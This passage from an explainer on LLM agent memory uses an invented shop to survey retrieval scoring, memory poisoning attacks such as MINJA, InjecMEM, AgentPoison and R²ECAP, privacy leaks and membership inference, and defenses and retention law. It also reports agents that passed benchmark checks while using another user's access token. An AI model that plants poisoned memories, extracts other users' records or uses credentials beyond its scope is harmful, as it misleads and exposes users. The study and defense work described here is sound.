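Tool limits also work only for rules that code can check, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted recipients. A rule like "explain your reasoning before you change the design" is hard to enforce in code, so it has to stay in the context as text. A sensible division is to control irreversible actions in the tool layer, reload the standing rules that the operator knows in advance, and use extraction for rules that users add along the way.

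### What survives the session

When the chat closes, the assembled string disappears, but many records made from it remain. The program may have saved the summary so that the next session can continue the task. Checkpoints and histories on disk contain everything the summary left out, including any passwords or addresses the user would not want kept. A list of extracted constraints may also remain. Several of the measures that protect rules during a task therefore leave more data to delete afterward.

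Cached model state can also remain after a request, though it is less visible. The software normally discards intermediate results, the keys K and values V from the attention formula, after a request. Some systems keep them in a key-value cache to save time when the same text comes up again. If a new request begins with exactly the same text, the cache for that beginning adds nothing the model wouldn't have computed anyway.

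Some newer designs keep the cache for a piece of earlier reasoning, discard what came before it, and load that cache into other conversations. The cached values for each token depend on the tokens before it, so the cache for a passage R₂ depends on whether the model read an earlier passage R₁. If the system deletes R₁ and keeps the cache for R₂, some of the influence of R₁ remains, although R₁ no longer appears anywhere as text.

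Zhu and colleagues turned this into an attack called R²ECAP. The attacker needs only ordinary access to a chat service that shares cached reasoning among its users. The attacker converses with the model to make it write a misleading passage followed by a harmless-looking one, and the system stores the cache of the second passage. When a later query exactly matched the one the attacker had prepared for, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer up to 79% of the time. When the system had to retrieve the cache for related but different queries, the attack succeeded in 16% to 46% of cases. A detector that inspected the visible text flagged 1% of the stored passages.

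To isolate the hidden part, the researchers compared this cache with one computed from the harmless-looking passage alone. The visible text was identical, but the original cache misled the models more often in every test. The experiments used three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and a type of shared store that is still mainly a research design, so we can infer little about large commercial services from the numbers. But the results show that reading the stored text is not enough to check a stored cache. Lin and colleagues conclude that an audit has to identify the inputs that went into the cache and the model that will use it.

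Closing the shop's chat therefore doesn't delete the customer's conversation. To delete it, the shop would have to find the saved summary, the checkpoints, the list of constraints, any retained cache and the ticket. The later section on deletion covers this cleanup.

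## Episodic memory: how past cases steer new decisions

When the shop's chat about the kettle closes, the ticket stays in the memory store as a record of the case. If another customer has a similar problem, the program can show the ticket to the model as an example, and the model tends to handle the new case the same way. The agent therefore improves from good tickets without any change to its weights, but it also repeats the error in a wrong or planted one.

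### What a case record holds and how the program finds it

The simplest case record pairs a request with what the agent did about it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that store different kinds of response. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records and stores the code it wrote to query the database. AgentDriver plans routes for a self-driving car and stores the path it chose. The third agent looks for attacks on networks of connected devices and stores its reasoning and the type of attack it predicted.

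The program needs an index to find past cases. Usually a small model turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The program embeds each new request and measures its cosine similarity to every stored embedding. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. EHRAgent retrieves the four closest cases, and AgentDriver retrieves only the closest.

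This kind of index covers only the request, so a search returns past tickets with similar questions, whether or not the agent handled them correctly.

### Scoring three tickets

Many agents look at more than similarity. The designers of the Generative Agents simulation ranked memories with a sum of three terms:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of hours since the program last retrieved the memory. A language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory enters the store. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. The program rescales each term so that the lowest value among the candidates becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then weights the three terms equally, with each α set to 1.

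Suppose a new customer reports a leaking kettle, and the invented shop has three past tickets:

| Past ticket | Hours since retrieval | Importance | Relevance | Rescaled terms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking kettle, refund paid after the customer showed a receipt | 720 | 3 | 0.82 | 0 + 0 + 1 | 1.00 |
| Leaking kettle, refund paid without a receipt by mistake | 48 | 4 | 0.78 | 1 + 0.17 + 0.90 | 2.07 |
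| Toaster fire, passed to a manager | 240 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.36 + 1 + 0 | 1.36 |

Before rescaling, the mistaken refund has a recency of 0.995⁴⁸, or about 0.79, and the correct refund has a recency of 0.995⁷²⁰, or about 0.03. If the program retrieves one ticket, the model gets the mistaken refund. If it retrieves two, the model also gets the toaster fire. The correct refund ranks last, although its text is the closest match.

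Rescaling exaggerates small differences when there are only three candidates, and a store with thousands of tickets would give less extreme results. But none of the terms measures whether the agent did the right thing. Retrieving the mistaken refund also resets the time since it was last used, which gives it an advantage in the next search.

### Imitation, with no attacker involved

Xiong and colleagues call the agent's tendency to copy "experience-following": the more closely a new request resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. To see its effect over time, they started each agent with a small set of cases, gave it between 1,200 and about 2,400 tasks, and varied the rule for adding new cases. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

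| Rule for adding cases | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Add everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Add what matches the known correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

The first two agents did worse when they stored every case than if they had learnt nothing after the start. The health-record agent finished with 2,411 cases when it stored everything and 1,012 under the strictest storage rule, and it did about three times as well with the smaller store.

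Part of the reason is that errors in stored cases lead to errors in new ones. The researchers ran the driving agent again with the same retrieved cases, but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The gap between the ordinary agent and this corrected version closed under the strictest rule but grew over time under the two looser ones, where a bad path led to another, which was stored and used as an example in turn.

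Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, although GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same tendency to copy. A stronger agent probably makes fewer mistakes that it could copy in later tasks. The strictest rule depended on an answer key, which a real shop doesn't have. The shop could have a person review a sample of refunds or have a language model judge them, but on the driving task, relying on a model's judgement gave worse results than adding no new cases to memory.

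### What an attacker needs in order to plant a case

An agent that copies its own mistakes will also copy a mistake that someone else has written for it. *AgentPoison* (2024), an early attack, assumed that the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory or knowledge base. The attacker inserted cases containing a trigger, a phrase optimised so that any later request containing it would retrieve those cases. According to Lin and colleagues, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the stored data poisoned. In the shop, however, only an employee or someone who had broken into the database could insert such a ticket, and a later request would have to contain the trigger.

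*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can inject memories into an agent without write access. In the attack, called MINJA, the attacker sends requests like any other user. The main assumption is that all users share one memory, so that a case from one person's session can serve as an example in another's.

The attacker wants the agent to treat requests about one thing as requests about another, for instance to fetch a second patient's data when asked about the first. The attacker asks a normal question about the first patient and adds a plausible reason for using the second patient's record. The agent accepts the reason, works through the task and stores the result. The attacker then asks similar questions with less and less of the added text. Each time, the program retrieves the earlier cases as examples,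 which lead the agent to make the same substitution. Eventually the store holds a normal-looking question followed by wrong reasoning that the agent wrote itself.

Dong and colleagues tested six combinations of agent, model and dataset, covering health records, web shopping and exam questions, with nine victim-target pairs in each. On average, 98.2% of the attack requests produced the intended record, and the rate was above 95% in every combination. Later requests about the victim led to the attacker's reasoning 76.8% of the time on average, with a range of 57.0% to 98.9%. An operator monitoring overall quality would probably not notice the attack, because performance on unrelated requests fell by less than two percentage points, except on the exam questions, where it fell by ten.

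The shopping agent stored only sessions in which it had carried out the request correctly, and the researchers expected users to judge whether it had. This offers little protection, because an attacker is the user in their own session and would be the one judging it.

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the attack to a single message. The attacker can't see or edit the memory but has full access to the language model's internals, which MINJA doesn't require. In practice, the target has to run an openly available model or one closely related to it.

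The message has two parts. The first is a passage full of words common to a topic, such as health, so that the program will retrieve it for many questions. The second is a short string, optimised against the model, that pushes the model towards a fixed answer wherever the string appears in the context. The main test used MemoryOS, a memory system that groups past exchanges by topic and matches them on embeddings and keywords. A passage that covers the topic broadly matches well on both.

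A string optimised for one 7-billion-parameter model still worked on a version that the researchers had trained further, but failed completely on the 3- and 14-billion-parameter models of the same family. When they optimised it on two small models together, it worked on the larger one 64.2% of the time once retrieved. The message can also arrive through a compromised tool, such as an email reader. Repairing the tool doesn't remove the record. (Web pages offer a similar route for planting false facts in semantic memory.)

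### Why 76.8% and 76.6% are not the same result

InjecMEM's best-known figure is a success rate of 76.6%, almost identical to MINJA's average of 76.8%. But the MINJA figure counts every test request about the victim, whether or not the program retrieved a planted case. The InjecMEM figure is conditional: it counts only the requests for which the planted record reached the model. The overall rate is the product of two probabilities:

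P(retrieved and followed) = P(retrieved) × P(followed | retrieved)

0.356 ≈ 0.465 × 0.766

InjecMEM's overall success rate on MemoryOS is therefore 35.6%, less than half of MINJA's. On MemGPT, the other system Tian and colleagues tested, it was 18.1%, because the injected memory was retrieved 37.2% of the time and the attack succeeded in 48.6% of those cases. The two attacks can't be ranked even by their overall rates, because the experiments used different models, targets and numbers of messages.

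The retrieval rate also falls as the experiment gets longer. The program retrieved InjecMEM's record for 61.4% of first questions on the topic, but for only 35.4% of the first 50, because other conversations had meanwhile filled the store. The 46.5% in the calculation is an average over short and long periods. If the conditional rate stayed at 76.6%, the overall rate for the first 50 questions would be about 27%.

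The overall rate estimates how many customers would get a wrong answer. The conditional rate measures how much harm a record can do once it is in the model's context, which helps a designer decide whether to check records at retrieval.

### How much protection correct cases give

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argued that MINJA's high success rates came from idealised conditions, in which the store held few legitimate cases. They repeated the attack on a health-record agent using one pair of patients and 50 versions of the attacker's text. Then they added six correct cases to the store, two of them about the victim, and varied how many cases the program retrieved. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

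| Store before the attack | Cases retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six correct cases | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six correct cases | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six correct cases | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

A normal question about the victim resembles other normal questions about that patient more than it resembles a planted record that also mentions someone else. Because there is room for only three cases, the correct ones often leave no space for the planted ones. Sunil and colleagues infer that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison this way.

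That is a broad conclusion to draw from one pair of patients and at most four attack messages. Dong and colleagues used up to 15 attack queries per pair. Their memory store also didn't stay empty, because they mixed 30 or 50 ordinary requests in with the attack, but none of these requests concerned the victim. The number of correct cases on the same subject may therefore matter more than the size of the store. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, MINJA's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one health dataset but stayed above 80% on another and on web shopping.

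The shop should be most careful about reusing cases for new products and new policies. A planted ticket about a common complaint would compete with hundreds of correct ones, but there would be no correct tickets yet about a kettle that went on sale this morning.

Retrieving fewer cases lowers the risk but also gives the agent less to learn from. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) reports that usefulness and risk rose and fell together at the retrieval stage across 11 models. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for writing to memory, in which the agents that save and retrieve most readily do better on long tasks but are easier to poison.

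### Attacks that appear only over several sessions

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated attack sequences against agents with memory. In an article in Stuff, the colleague describes four kinds of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoors triggered by a cue, and slow drift, in which behaviour changes gradually. Backdoors and slow drift could pass checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. Sometimes the agent's behaviour looked more worrying and then less worrying before the attack developed. A security team that investigated an early alarm and saw the behaviour return to normal could wrongly close the case.

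The researchers simulated these attacks, so the total of 2,614 does not measure how common they are in practice. The article also does not report how often the checks failed. It recommends testing an agent over a whole sequence of interactions. The benchmark *MemoryDojo* (2026) takes this approach. Its attacker changes what a tool returns in one session but leaves the user's requests and all later tool results unchanged, so any effect in later sessions must come through memory.

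Checking records one at a time can also miss harm that arises when an agent combines them. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) presents an attack, EvoBreak, built from several tasks and stored experiences that are each harmless on their own. Suppose one of the shop's tickets shows the agent letting a regular customer send a receipt after the refund, and another shows it closing a case because no receipt arrived within a week. Each decision might be reasonable, but an agent that retrieves both tickets could conclude that it may pay first and never follow up.

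A check at retrieval can at least examine the combination the model is about to see. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that safety violations increased as memory accumulated across eight memory designs. It also tested a detector that performs this kind of check, which caught 97.0% and 98.4% of the risky cases in two held-out sets. Those figures don't include false alarms, and the false alarm rate would determine whether a busy returns desk could use the detector.

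### Recording who wrote a case

Lin and colleagues address the moment of writing in Verifiable Memory Governance, a set of five requirements for agent memory. The first is write authorisation:

WA(Mₜ) := ∀m ∈ Mₜ, src(m) ≠ ⊥ ∧ auth_W(src(m), m, t_w(m)) = 1

Mₜ is the memory at time t, src(m) is the principal that item m came from, and ⊥ means no source is on record. The function auth_W returns 1 only if the system has authenticated the source, tied it to this write, and found that the policy in force at the time of the write, t_w(m), allowed the write. The condition holds if every item in memory passes. The model can't satisfy it by adding a note that says "approved", because the system evaluates the policy itself.

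The result depends on whom the system names as the source. In a MINJA attack, the agent itself writes the harmful reasoning, so a ticket that lists "support agent" as its source meets the condition, but the shop learns nothing from it. The system has to record the customer whose message led to the reasoning, or the sender of the email if the text came in through a tool.

With that name on file, the shop can find every case that came from a suspicious account. It can also refuse to use one customer's ticket as an example for another until an employee has reviewed it, which would limit leaks between customers as well. Dong and colleagues rightly object that attackers can hijack accounts to get past isolation and split the work among several people to get past request limits. But taking over a particular customer's account is harder than opening a chat.

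Write authorisation checks whether a record may be stored, but not whether it is true. A MINJA attacker may be a genuine customer who is entitled to have a ticket, so to stop the attack at this point, the shop would have to judge the content of the message. Dong and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o. An instruction written for the health-record attack caught 131 of 135 attack requests on one health dataset, but none of 135 on the shopping agent. A general instruction to flag anything risky caught 53 of the shopping attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests on the health dataset.

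### Keeping the outcome with the case

The formula that ranked the shop's tickets did not account for whether the agent had been right. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) labels each record with that information. Its records are short lessons extracted from cases rather than whole cases, but the same labels would work for tickets.

After each task, MemGuard uses a language model as a verifier, which reads what the agent did along with visible evidence such as error messages and test results. The verifier scores four criteria from 1 to 5: whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the steps ran properly, and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. MemGuard rescales each score v to between 0 and 1 using (v − 1)/4, then averages the four into a reward. To allow for the verifier's uncertainty, it uses the probabilities the verifier gives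 to all five scores, not just the most likely one. Borderline cases get up to two further readings, one focused on evidence and one on risk.

Each record then carries four labels:

dₘ = (Rₘ, cₘ, ℓₘ, νₘ)

Each MemGuard record has four labels: a reward, a confidence, a verdict (success, failure or uncertain) and the time of the check. A record becomes active only if its reward is at least 0.70 and its confidence at least 0.60. MemGuard can keep a failure as a warning, so the agent learns what to avoid without receiving the failed steps as instructions to follow. The labels continue to affect which records the program retrieves, which one prevails when two conflict, and which ones it archives.

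MemGuard had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations of four benchmarks and four models. Its largest gain over the best earlier memory system was 7.9 percentage points, on a set of web tasks. A version that used the verifier only to decide what to admit to memory did worse than the full system in every combination, so keeping the labels improved results beyond what filtering alone achieved.

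The design is meant to keep out failed, accidental and outdated experience, though, and a planted case can look like a success. For example, a verifier might give the shop's mistaken refund 5 for completing the task, 3 for evidence, 5 for running properly and 3 for applying elsewhere. These convert to 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75, above the threshold. The missing receipt lowers the score but doesn't block the record. A shop that cares about receipts should use ordinary code to check for one as a separate condition.

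Sunil and colleagues show that a model can badly misjudge which records to trust when it is under attack. They built a filter that gives each candidate record a trust score from 0 to 1. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, so the agent gained no new memory. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave them all the maximum score, although 54 of them were poisoned. A label that stays with the record then does harm, because a poisoned record keeps its perfect score every time the agent retrieves it.

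### Adding corrections and letting old cases fade

If an employee finds the mistaken refund and edits the ticket, the edit destroys the evidence of what the agent did and when, which the shop needs in order to find other refunds that copied it. In an append-only log, nobody can change an existing entry. The employee instead adds a new one to record that the agent paid this refund in error, and links it to the original. Lin and colleagues likewise keep the audit history out of any rollback, so that restoring an earlier memory doesn't erase the record of what went wrong. They add that the history remains subject to deletion rules, since old tickets contain personal data.

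A log of this kind won't stop the agent from copying the error again if the search returns the original ticket without the correction. The program has to retrieve the two together or drop the corrected case from the examples. It also has to restrict who can add corrections. In MINJA, the attacker adds text to a health-record question claiming that one patient's data has moved to another patient's record, which is in effect a false correction. A log that accepts corrections from anyone would record that claim as a valid one.

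Decay gives older cases less weight at retrieval. This helps when policies or products change, and it means a planted case that nobody discovers will eventually lose influence. Dong and colleagues note that an attacker can avoid the effect by planting the record shortly before the victim's request. Sunil and colleagues' trust filter also reduced scores with age, but when they simulated retrieval, all 82 accepted records stayed above the cut-off. If age is counted from the last retrieval, as in the Generative Agents formula, a planted case that is retrieved often loses little weight.

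Other deletion rules consider how a record has been used instead of its age. Xiong and colleagues deleted cases that the program had rarely retrieved, which cut the health-record agent's strictly checked store from 1,012 cases to 302 without reducing accuracy. A second rule deleted cases that had often led to poor results when the agent used them as examples, and it raised accuracy from 38.89% to 42.65%. But that rule depends on correct judgments of the results. With a language model as the judge, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.67% to 53.08%. The first rule is also weak against poisoning because it keeps the cases the program retrieves most, even if an attacker planted them.

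Decay can even help an attacker. In the health-record tests, correct cases about the victim did the most to keep planted cases out of the context, and in a working system many of the correct cases will be old. If the shop decays every ticket at the same rate, last year's properly checked refunds will count for less than a ticket planted this morning. It would be safer to decay unreviewed tickets quickly and keep reviewed ones at full weight until the policy they followed changes.

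## Episodic memory: who may read case histories and how long they are kept

Keeping many old, checked tickets helps protect the shop from a planted case, but those tickets also hold a lot of information about its customers. The returns policy contains no customer's address and the refund script needs little more than an order number, but a ticket contains whatever the customer typed, such as that the kettle scalded a child, that the buyer is in hospital until Friday, or that the refund should go to a new account since the divorce. The agent may have needed one of those details, but the program saved them all because a case record is a copy of what happened.

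*FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of five commercial agents over about 3,800 conversations, found that they stored information including demographic details, family relationships and health information. Agents also collect some personal data by accident. A photographed receipt lists everything else the user bought, and an agent that opens a spreadsheet to repair a formula may read the salaries in it. Testing whether the agent completed its task won't reveal this, so the benchmark in *Who Remembers What?* (2026) includes separate tests of what memory retains and leaks.

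### How a record reaches the wrong person

The simplest data leak needs no attacker. Suppose the shop keeps every customer's tickets in one index and searches it by similarity. Ana writes that her kettle leaks, and the closest match is Ben's ticket, which describes the same problem and includes his address. The program puts Ben's ticket in Ana's chat, and the model may repeat any of it. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, *MemLeak* (2026) traced leaks between simulated users to this kind of pooled retrieval.

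A leak can be less obvious when the store holds lessons instead of transcripts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose shared agent learns one member's preferred settings for crystallography experiments. A colleague later asks what the group is working on, and the agent's summary reveals an unpublished project, even though no single line in the store was secret.

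An agent can also act on another person's record. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studied agents that kept several users' passwords in one shared memory. Misuse occurred mainly when the memory had no password for the current user and supplied a single one belonging to someone else, worded as if it were the current user's. Misuse nearly disappeared when the current user's own password was also present. In 29 runs, the agent passed the benchmark's official check while using another user's access token, so a developer who looked only at task success would have missed the misuse.

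*ADAM* is an attack that extracts other people's records from an agent's memory by questioning the agent. It estimates from the replies what kinds of record the memory holds, then chooses its next questions to draw out records it has not yet seen. It reached success rates of up to 100%, but that rate does not show how much of a store the attack can extract. According to Lin and colleagues, an attempt counts as a success if it recovers at least one new record. Twenty attempts that each recovered one new ticket from a different customer would score 100% and expose 0.2% of a store of 10,000 tickets.

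### Testing whether a known record is in the store

A membership inference attack starts from a statement the attacker already has and tests whether the agent's memory contains it. Confirmation alone can be harmful. For example, an employer could confirm a suspicion that a worker has consulted a health assistant about a particular illness.

Chen, Pang and Wang (2026), in *MRMMIA*, tested this on chat agents. Their method asks several detailed questions about the statement and has a second language model rate how well each reply matches it. If the attacker sees only the replies, the score is the average rating:

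s = (1/K) Σᵢ Mᵣ(x, qᵢ, rᵢ)

Here x is the statement, qᵢ is one of K questions, rᵢ is the agent's reply and Mᵣ is the rating. The attacker concludes that the statement is in memory if s passes a threshold. Five questions were roughly enough because a stored memory is usually one short sentence.

The table shows the share of stored statements that the attack identified in one memory system, Mem0, with its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of statements that were not stored. The columns are three collections of personal facts and conversations.

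| What the attacker can see | PerLTQA | LoCoMo | MSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies only | 72.1% | 45.2% | 83.8% |
| Replies and the probability of each word | 78.3% | 55.9% | 87.2% |
| The retrieved memories as well | 96.3% | 87.5% | 98.8% |

An agent can often guess a fact from related ones, so a simple question is an unreliable test of what its memory holds. In one example, the memory recorded that a credit card app sends out special offers, but not that the user received any. Asked directly, the agent seemed to confirm that she did. When the question also asked what in its memory supported the answer, its reply showed that it was inferring. Without such follow-up questions, the first row of the table would fall to 0%.

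Even with a 1% error rate, the attack works much better for checking one well-founded suspicion than for testing many statements. If ten of 1,000 candidate statements are in the store, the attack on PerLTQA would find about seven of them and wrongly flag about ten others. The attacker also needs the exact statement, or something close to it, and a way to talk to the agent while it is using the victim's memory, for example through a hijacked account or a pooled store.

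Chen and colleagues told the agent, in its system prompt, never to reveal, confirm or deny a stored detail. With only the replies visible, the detection rate on PerLTQA fell from 72.1% to 68.9%. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one might follow the instruction more reliably, but the private record would still be in the context and its protection would still depend on the model following the instruction.

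Storing less detail helps more. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that keeping summaries instead of raw records substantially reduced extraction but slightly reduced personalisation.

### Three places to check ownership

The shop can also stop Ben's ticket from reaching Ana's chat. *MemLeak* (Lin et al.) reports that any one of three measures blocked the leak in its experiments: dividing the store, filtering the search by owner, or checking the owner of each search result.

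Separate stores are the easiest to reason about, because a search of Ana's store can't find Ben's ticket. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises its customers to partition memory by session, user, tenant (an organisation that shares the service with others), agent and group, and to allow access across partitions only as an exception that someone explicitly grants. The drawback of separate stores is that the agent can't learn from one customer's case how to handle another's.

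An ownership filter keeps all records in one shared index and limits each search to the records the searcher may read. In *AIM* (2026), every record is labelled with the user and agent that own it and marked public or private. Only the user who created a record may change or delete it, even if it is public. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) lets an agent see only the items it owns and those marked as shared. A missing or malformed mark counts as private, so a developer's mistake hides data instead of exposing it. In 450 trials with everything private, no agent saw another's item. The rule runs in one central layer, so an agent can't get around it by leaving out its own filter.

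The last check is on the results, just before the text enters the context window. It catches earlier errors, such as a search of the wrong index, but it can leave the agent with too little information.

### Two customers and one search

Lin and colleagues state what all three measures have to achieve as principal-scoped retrieval, another of the five requirements in Verifiable Memory Governance:

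PS(Mₜ) := ∀q, π, R(q, π, Mₜ) ⊆ {m ∈ Mₜ : π ∈ scope(m)}

For every query q and every principal π who makes it, the search R may return only items whose scope includes π. The scope of an item is the set of principals currently allowed to use it. Suppose Ana asks about her leaking kettle, and the program retrieves the two closest matches from these three:

| Record | Scope | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
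| Ben's ticket about a leaking kettle | Ben, returns staff | 0.91 |
| Ana's ticket about a toaster | Ana, returns staff | 0.62 |
| Reviewed example without customer details | All customers, returns staff | 0.58 |

An unrestricted search returns Ben's ticket and Ana's, which breaks the condition because Ana is not in the scope of Ben's ticket. If the program checks ownership only after the search, it discards Ben's ticket and is left with Ana's, an old complaint about a toaster. If it filters during the search, it returns Ana's ticket and the reviewed example, which explains what to do about kettles. For Ben, the same filter would allow his own ticket and the reviewed example.

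The result depends on whose name the program supplies as π. The support agent works for the returns staff, who may read all three records. If the program runs the search in the agent's name, Ben's ticket is within scope, so the condition holds and Ana still reads Ben's address. The program must run the search in the name of the customer in the chat, and the shop must first verify that customer's identity, because the filter can't detect a hijacked account.

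The formula also covers only searches that return stored entries. If a nightly job merges Ben's ticket into a note on kettle complaints that every customer's chat can use, Ana's chat may be able to read Ben's address. Lin and colleagues therefore require a separate check on summaries, based on the entries that went into them. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues more broadly that isolation has to apply to merging, publication, deletion and audit as well as to storage and search.

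A search that never returns anything would satisfy the condition, so Lin and colleagues add a usefulness test. On permitted tasks, the agent must reach a set score that it could not reach with its memory switched off.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) aims to keep some of the benefit of pooling. Its agents share reusable experience across users but keep each user's preferences in a separate channel that only that user's agent consults. This division seems good for kettles, but it would not have protected the crystallographer, whose reusable experience was the sensitive part.

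Isolation between users also does not help when the leak starts inside the victim's own account. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes a malicious tool that gets an agent to hand over its own user's records.

### Replies that prompt the user to say more

An agent that reads only the right customer's history can still lead the customer to add personal details to it. Suppose Ana once mentioned that she was buying a kettle for her daughter's flat. Months later, the agent helpfully asks whether the replacement should go to her daughter again. Ana says yes, but adds that her daughter has moved to Leeds for a nursing job, so the ticket now records the daughter's city and occupation.

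Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, measured this effect with 300 simulated users. Each had 24 attributes, such as age, income and health insurance, taken from one respondent to the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. A language model played each user in 80 sessions with a support agent. In both conditions, the program added a summary of every session to a record, but the agent could read the record during conversations in only one. Any difference between the two records therefore came from how the conversations went.

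Every fifth session, the support model tried to infer all the attributes from the full record. Kaneko and colleagues call the result leakage:

Leak(s) = (1/N) Σₚ Σₐ wₐ · 1[ŷₚ,ₛ,ₐ = yₚ,ₐ]

N is the number of users. The last term is 1 if the guess ŷ about attribute a of user p after session s matches the true value y, and 0 otherwise. The weights wₐ are smaller for overlapping attributes, such as personal and household income.

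By the later sessions, leakage was higher with memory for all four support models, and the gap generally grew over time. Users' opening messages were equally revealing with or without memory, since the agent had not yet spoken. After the agent replied, 18.5% of user messages revealed an attribute's exact value with memory, compared with 12.1% without. More than a third of the agent's replies with memory used something from an earlier session, often taking it for granted, and users tended to confirm it or leave it unchallenged.

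To test whether the effect is self-reinforcing, the researchers resumed the runs at session 40 and removed every mention of some attributes from the agent's replies for ten sessions. First disclosures of an exact value fell from 58 to 37 per 1,000 attributes. That drop was 2.3 times what they had predicted from each reply's effect on the next message alone, which means that one mention also makes later mentions more likely.

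Users who corrected a wrong guess disclosed the right answer, and refusing to answer could also count against them. When simulated users were told not to state their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it 14 percentage points more often than those with it. After a refusal, the model was more likely to guess "not covered", which was unfair to insured people who preferred not to say.

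The most effective remedy was to instruct the agent not to state, presuppose or ask about a personal attribute unless the user raised it. When Kaneko and colleagues compared remedies on two open models, this instruction reduced leakage to about the level without memory, left helpfulness unchanged and kept most of the improvement in continuity between sessions. Anonymising the summaries before storage lost most of that improvement.

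The users were simulated, although a pilot with eight people had results in the same direction. Memory can also reduce leakage at first, because users don't have to repeat themselves; with one model this lasted for up to half the run. The risk is probably small for the shop, whose customers return something twice a year. A personal assistant that someone consults every day is closer to the conditions of the experiment.

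### When a colleague leaves the project

Ana's right to read her own ticket rarely changes, but other access rights in a workplace change often. *Collaborative Memory* (2025), according to Lin and colleagues, represents these rights as a graph that links principals to resources and changes over time. If someone moves to another team, an administrator removes a link, and the next search uses the updated graph. If each record instead stored a list of permitted readers from the day it was written, someone would have to find and correct the list in every record.

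Lin and colleagues propose a test for such changes. In it, a project assistant stores a restricted software configuration for a collaborator and uses it to draft handover notes. The tester then continues the same history in three versions: the collaborator keeps access, loses it, or loses it and later regains it. At each step the tester records what the search returns, what reaches the model and what the assistant discloses. The first difference between the versions shows where a fault lies.

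After the collaborator loses access, the assistant should leave the configuration out of the next handover note, but it may still follow the old policy and include it. When access returns, the assistant may retrieve its own earlier refusal as a past case and refuse again, although the collaborator is entitled to the file. This second failure is peculiar to episodic memory. The assistant has to check the permission system every time rather than rely on a record of how an earlier request turned out.

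If only a record's creator may change it, nobody can correct or delete it after the creator leaves and their account is closed. An organisation with this rule needs a way to transfer ownership, preferably before the creator's last day.

### How long to keep a case

If the shop sells to customers in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs its tickets. Article 5 allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. It sets no fixed period, so the shop has to choose one and be able to justify it. The article also limits the use of data to the purposes for which the organisation collected it. A customer who describes a child's scald to get a refund has not clearly agreed to let the agent use that account as an example in later cases.

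Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased on several grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent the organisation relied on. The organisation normally has one month to respond. It may refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets a minimum time for keeping some records. High-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and education, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August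 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so these dates are worth checking against the current text. A desk that refunds kettles is unlikely to count as high-risk, but tax law will still require it to keep records of its refunds, usually for years.

On paper the two laws fit together. The GDPR makes an exception for legal duties, and the six-month minimum in the AI Act gives way where data protection law provides otherwise. The practical trouble starts when one ticket serves as the agent's memory, the accounts and the audit trail all at once, because the longest retention period then applies to everything in it. The shop could divide the ticket like this:

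| Part of the case | Who can retrieve it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation and attachments | The agent, in that customer's chats only | When the time for returns and disputes has passed |
| Order number, amount and date of the refund | Accounts staff | At the end of the period in tax law |
| Log of which records the agent read and which rule it applied | Auditors | After a fixed period, at least six months if the AI Act requires it |
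| Reviewed example without personal details | The agent, in any chat | When the policy it illustrates changes |

The third row helps little if the log copies each prompt in full, because the log then becomes a second store of conversations that is kept longer and monitored by fewer people. Lin and colleagues note that a record of which item came from which need not retain the deleted text. The log can hold a ticket's number instead. But if the shop can still match that number to Ana, the number remains personal data under the GDPR, so the log needs an expiry date too.

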